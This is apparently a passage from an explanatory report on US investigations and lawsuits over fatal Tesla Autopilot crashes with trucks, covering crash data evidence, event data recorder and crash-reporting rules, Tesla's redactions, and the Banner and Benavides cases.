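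The two agencies disagreed on this point. Eight months later, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's monitoring of the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged. They differed partly because NHTSA gave Tesla credit for the lockout it added in September 2016, but the NTSB also knew of the lockout and still asked Tesla for better monitoring. Both findings can stand because the agencies were answering different legal questions.

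NHTSA also calculated that crashes with airbag deployments fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. This was weak evidence for Autosteer, because the calculation included all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. Only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation. In 2019, Quality Control Systems, a consultancy that had sued to obtain the data, reported that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records. Among the 5,714 with complete records, it found that the crash rate rose after installation.

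NHTSA said that closing the case "does not constitute a finding" that no defect existed, and it reserved the right to act later. It used that right in the investigation that led to the 2023 recall.

### Reconstructing the Williston crash

The NTSB learned of the Williston crash only seven weeks after it happened, when NHTSA opened its investigation. By then the truck was back in service, and the NTSB never examined it. Its investigators found the trailer at a salvage yard in July and compared it with police photographs to check that nobody had altered it.

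Measurements of the road at Williston helped rule out its design as a cause. A scan showed that the median, turning lane and shoulders were together 78 feet wide, enough for the 72-foot truck to wait between the two directions of traffic, so its driver did not need to hurry through the turn. For a design speed of 70 mph, US guidelines recommend that a truck driver turning left across such a road be able to see 842 feet, the distance a car covers at that speed in the 8.2 seconds allowed for the turn. The calculated sight distance was 1,132 feet.

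The most detailed evidence came from a memory card in the car. The Model S stored some measurements at regular intervals and others only when something changed, such as when the driver switched a system on, and gave each a GPS-derived timestamp. Tesla gave the NTSB data from the 42 hours before the crash, covering 53 variables and 42 types of error message. A burst of fault codes fixed the time of impact at 4:36:12.7 p.m.

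No commercially available tool could read the Tesla vehicle data, so investigators depended on Tesla to retrieve and interpret them with its own software. The NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. The manufacturer also has an interest in the outcome of the investigation.

Investigators can still check parts of a company's data against outside evidence. The Williston log shows the demand on the motor falling steadily from about 9.7 seconds before impact, as it would when a car starts downhill. At 74 mph, the car was about 1,050 feet from the truck at that point. This is close to the crest of the hill, which highway plans place 1,132 feet from the junction. The match supports the recorded speed and timing, but it can't confirm what the log shows about Autopilot.

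Tesla could not supply the car's route, so investigators worked it out from the starting point, the few possible roads, and the car's speeds and turns. The images they recovered from the car's camera showed an earlier, unrelated event.

### Better evidence from Delray Beach

Three years later, investigators had much more evidence. Tesla gave the NTSB a 26-page report from the car's event data recorder, the car's detailed logs, about six seconds of video from the forward-facing camera, and still images from all eight cameras. Investigators also had footage of the crash from the farm's security camera, which was independent of Tesla.

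The NTSB estimated from the Tesla's video that the truck was traveling at 11 mph. An analyst can make such an estimate by measuring how far a point on the truck moves between two video frames and dividing by the time between them.

The six-second video shows the truck setting off, but it starts after the driver switched on Autosteer, which is known only from the car's data.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it often cannot show |
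|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, accelerator and brake use just before a crash | Whether driving automation was on |
| Manufacturer's logs | System state, set speed, alerts, force on the steering wheel | Why the software did not respond |
| Forward-facing video | When another vehicle came into view and how it moved | What the software recognised or the driver noticed |
| Road measurements and scans | Sight lines, distances and the point of impact | When each driver began to react |
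| Phone records | Calls and text messages | Use of an app, or where the driver was looking |

Investigators' weakest evidence is about what the car detected. The NTSB found no record that the Williston car had identified the truck, but a log contains only what its designers chose to store, so a system could briefly detect something and discard it without recording it. At Delray Beach, Tesla provided the account that a camera had detected the truck inconsistently. To check such an account, an outside expert would need the sensor data, the software version in the car, and the software's confidence scores for each image.

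Investigators also have difficulty establishing what the driver was doing, because steering and brake data do not show where he was looking. Images from a camera aimed at him would be better evidence, if the car kept them.

Data on which controls the driver used can change how a crash is interpreted. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the NTSB established that the driver had overridden the system, and that NHTSA was also investigating. An override means the driver took at least some control, but it does not explain why he did so or show whether the system had behaved properly beforehand.

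### What the recorder rules require

An event data recorder is usually part of the computer that controls the airbags. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data and saves them when it detects a crash. US rules do not require carmakers to install one, but carmakers that do must record a minimum set of data in a specified format and make sure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available.

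The Williston car had no event data recorder that met the federal standard. NHTSA estimated that about 92% of light vehicles from the 2010 model year had one. But by 2017 the NTSB found that the share without one was growing, because carmakers were developing their own ways of storing data. It also considered the 15 types of data required by the standard inadequate to show even who or what was controlling an automated car.

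The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand crashes involving automation. It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and said the data should be readily available to investigators.

In December 2024, NHTSA amended its rules for event data recorders to require 20 seconds of data before a crash instead of five, with ten readings a second instead of two. The amendment was originally due to apply from September 2027. A car at 69 mph travels about 15 metres between readings at the old rate and three at the new one, so the new data will show much more precisely when a driver braked. But the amendment did not require recorders to store the state of the driving automation.

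The longer, 20-second record is particularly useful for underrides, in which the airbags may deploy late or not at all. At Williston they deployed when the car hit a utility pole, 8.4 seconds after it hit the trailer. If that deployment had triggered a standard recorder, a five-second record would have begun 3.4 seconds after the car hit the trailer and missed the approach, while a 20-second record would have begun 11.6 seconds before the car hit the trailer. Recorders must also trigger when speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, but a car sliding under a trailer may lose speed too gradually to meet that threshold.

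European rules on crash data go further than US rules. The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, also requires a separate record of when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. The US recorder rules have no equivalent requirement, though such a record would settle many disputes about whether the driver or the system was driving.

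### The Standing General Order and its 2025 changes

Investigators can use recorders and logs only if they learn of the crash. Before 2021, NHTSA's sources of timely crash notifications were limited and inconsistent between manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). NHTSA addressed this with the Standing General Order, which relies on its existing power to demand information from companies. The order's legal purpose is to help the agency check whether companies are meeting their duty to sell vehicles free of safety defects.

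After the 2024 presidential election, Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order as "excessive" data collection, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters report. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported at that time. The company reportedly disliked the requirement and thought the data could mislead consumers. This concern was reasonable, since Tesla's larger fleet and fuller crash data both raised its count.

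NHTSA instead relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, concludes that the basic structure survived but that the duties became significantly lighter. The main changes were:

- **Deadline:** Companies no longer have to report the most serious crashes within one day, as Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, explains. They now have five calendar days after learning of a crash, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.
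- **Duplicates:** FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports that a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported.
- **Minor damage:** The Automotive Service Association, which represents repair shops, says that crashes of automated vehicles with less than $1,000 of damage no longer need a report.

Fewer duplicates should make the data easier to use, and a five-day deadline may produce more accurate first reports. But evidence can disappear quickly, as the truck's engine data did at Williston.

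The order is also less secure than a regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule. Companies were still filing reports in the summer of 2026. In a supporting statement that year, the Department of Transportation justified continuing to collect the reports partly by saying that the technologies involved fundamentally alter the task of driving. It is unclear when a permanent rule might follow.

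### The dispute over redacted reports

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, and Tesla does so almost every time. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* (2026) reports that the company redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Artvoice is a local news site and not a strong source, but its account is consistent with other reporting on Tesla's redactions.

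Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Popa found all three fields blacked out in the reports on the two Model 3s that had stopped on freeways before other vehicles hit them.

The coded fields in crash reports often don't show whether a truck was crossing the road, so redacting the narratives removes important information about crashes with heavy vehicles. According to Artvoice, Tesla accounts for 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, so its redactions affect most of the data.

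In 2026, journalists began working around the redactions by matching the reports to publicly known crashes. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) introduced Electrek's project to do this. A later article, *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), reported 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July, including four fatal ones that nobody had publicly connected to Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more matches in November.

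These matches show that the systems were reportedly in use in crashes the public had regarded as ordinary, but not that the systems caused the crashes. Tesla's fleet and the use of the systems have both grown, so the record total for July doesn't show that the systems are becoming more dangerous.

Tesla has a plausible commercial reason to withhold software versions, since competitors could use them to compare how successive releases perform. The case for redacting nearly every narrative is weaker, because the narratives describe events on public roads, some of which police reports also describe, and other large carmakers publish theirs. NHTSA can still investigate defects because it can read the unredacted reports, so the redactions mainly prevent outsiders from checking the agency's work.

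NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla files crash reports. It opened the case in August 2025 after finding that Tesla had submitted some of them months late.

### The lawsuit over Delray Beach

In a civil case, the families of those killed can use the court's powers to demand documents, data and testimony from a carmaker. However, they cannot rely on the NTSB's conclusions, because federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. This helps to keep the agency's investigations separate from arguments about blame. The agency's rules treat its investigators' factual reports differently, so a jury may still see measurements and recorded data. Each side then has to hire experts to explain that evidence.

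The family of Jeremy Banner, the driver killed at Delray Beach, sued Tesla in a Florida state court. The family wanted compensation and punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct. In Florida, a plaintiff needs a judge's permission to seek punitive damages and must first offer evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

In November 2023, Judge Reid Scott of the Palm Beach County Circuit Court gave that permission. He found reasonable evidence that Tesla's managers and engineers, including Elon Musk, knew that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic and still let drivers use it where there was such traffic. The Williston crash was important to his reasoning because it had given Tesla warning of the problem almost three years earlier.

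Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed the decision in February 2025, citing Tesla's warnings to drivers and the system's compliance with the industry and regulatory standards of the time. The ruling removed the risk of punitive damages but did not decide whether Autopilot was defective or whether Tesla owed the family compensation. The case does not appear to have reached a jury, and it is unclear whether the family settled.

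At trial, a jury would also have had to consider Banner's own share of the fault, which would have reduced his family's compensation. Suppose the jury put the loss at $30 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the truck driver, 35% to Banner and 25% to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would owe $7.5 million, and the family could not recover the $10.5 million for Banner's share. Florida changed its law in 2023, and for crashes since then, a person more than 50% at fault generally recovers nothing for negligence. This change makes it considerably harder for drivers who relied too heavily on automation to win their cases.

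### The Benavides verdict

The plaintiffs in the best-known Autopilot trial were bystanders, so they did not face that difficulty. On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. She died, and he was severely injured.

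The jury had to decide whether Tesla should answer for a driver's inattention when its system operates on a road with junctions. The Florida truck crashes raise the same question, although no truck was involved in this case. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who was overriding the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged misplaced trust. Their lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" alone showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. NHTSA had expressly excluded the name from its 2016–17 investigation.

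In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving McGee with the other 67%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums awarded against Tesla:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
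| **Total** | **$242.6 million** |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of losses totaling about $129 million. The much larger punitive damages concern only Tesla's conduct, so the jury's finding that the driver was mostly at fault did not reduce them. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

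### How the plaintiffs obtained the crash data

The case also shows the danger of depending on a manufacturer for evidence. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer and found signs that the car had sent Tesla a copy shortly after the crash. Tesla later found its copy and denied deliberately hiding it.

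Whatever the reason for the failure, police and the victims' families went without important evidence for years. Few plaintiffs can afford an expert to extract data from a damaged computer. If the recorder rules had required automation data in a format independent investigators could read, the plaintiffs would not have needed a hacker to establish the basic facts.

### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

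Several groups, including the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies object to a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. A similar argument about industry standards helped Tesla avoid punitive damages in the Banner case. But if following common practice were a complete defence, no carmaker would be liable for a weakness that all of them shared, such as emergency braking that does not respond to crossing trucks.

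The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or, if it does not, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. A limit based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million and would cut the punitive award by $72 million, while one based on the plaintiffs' total loss would be about $387 million and would leave the award unchanged.
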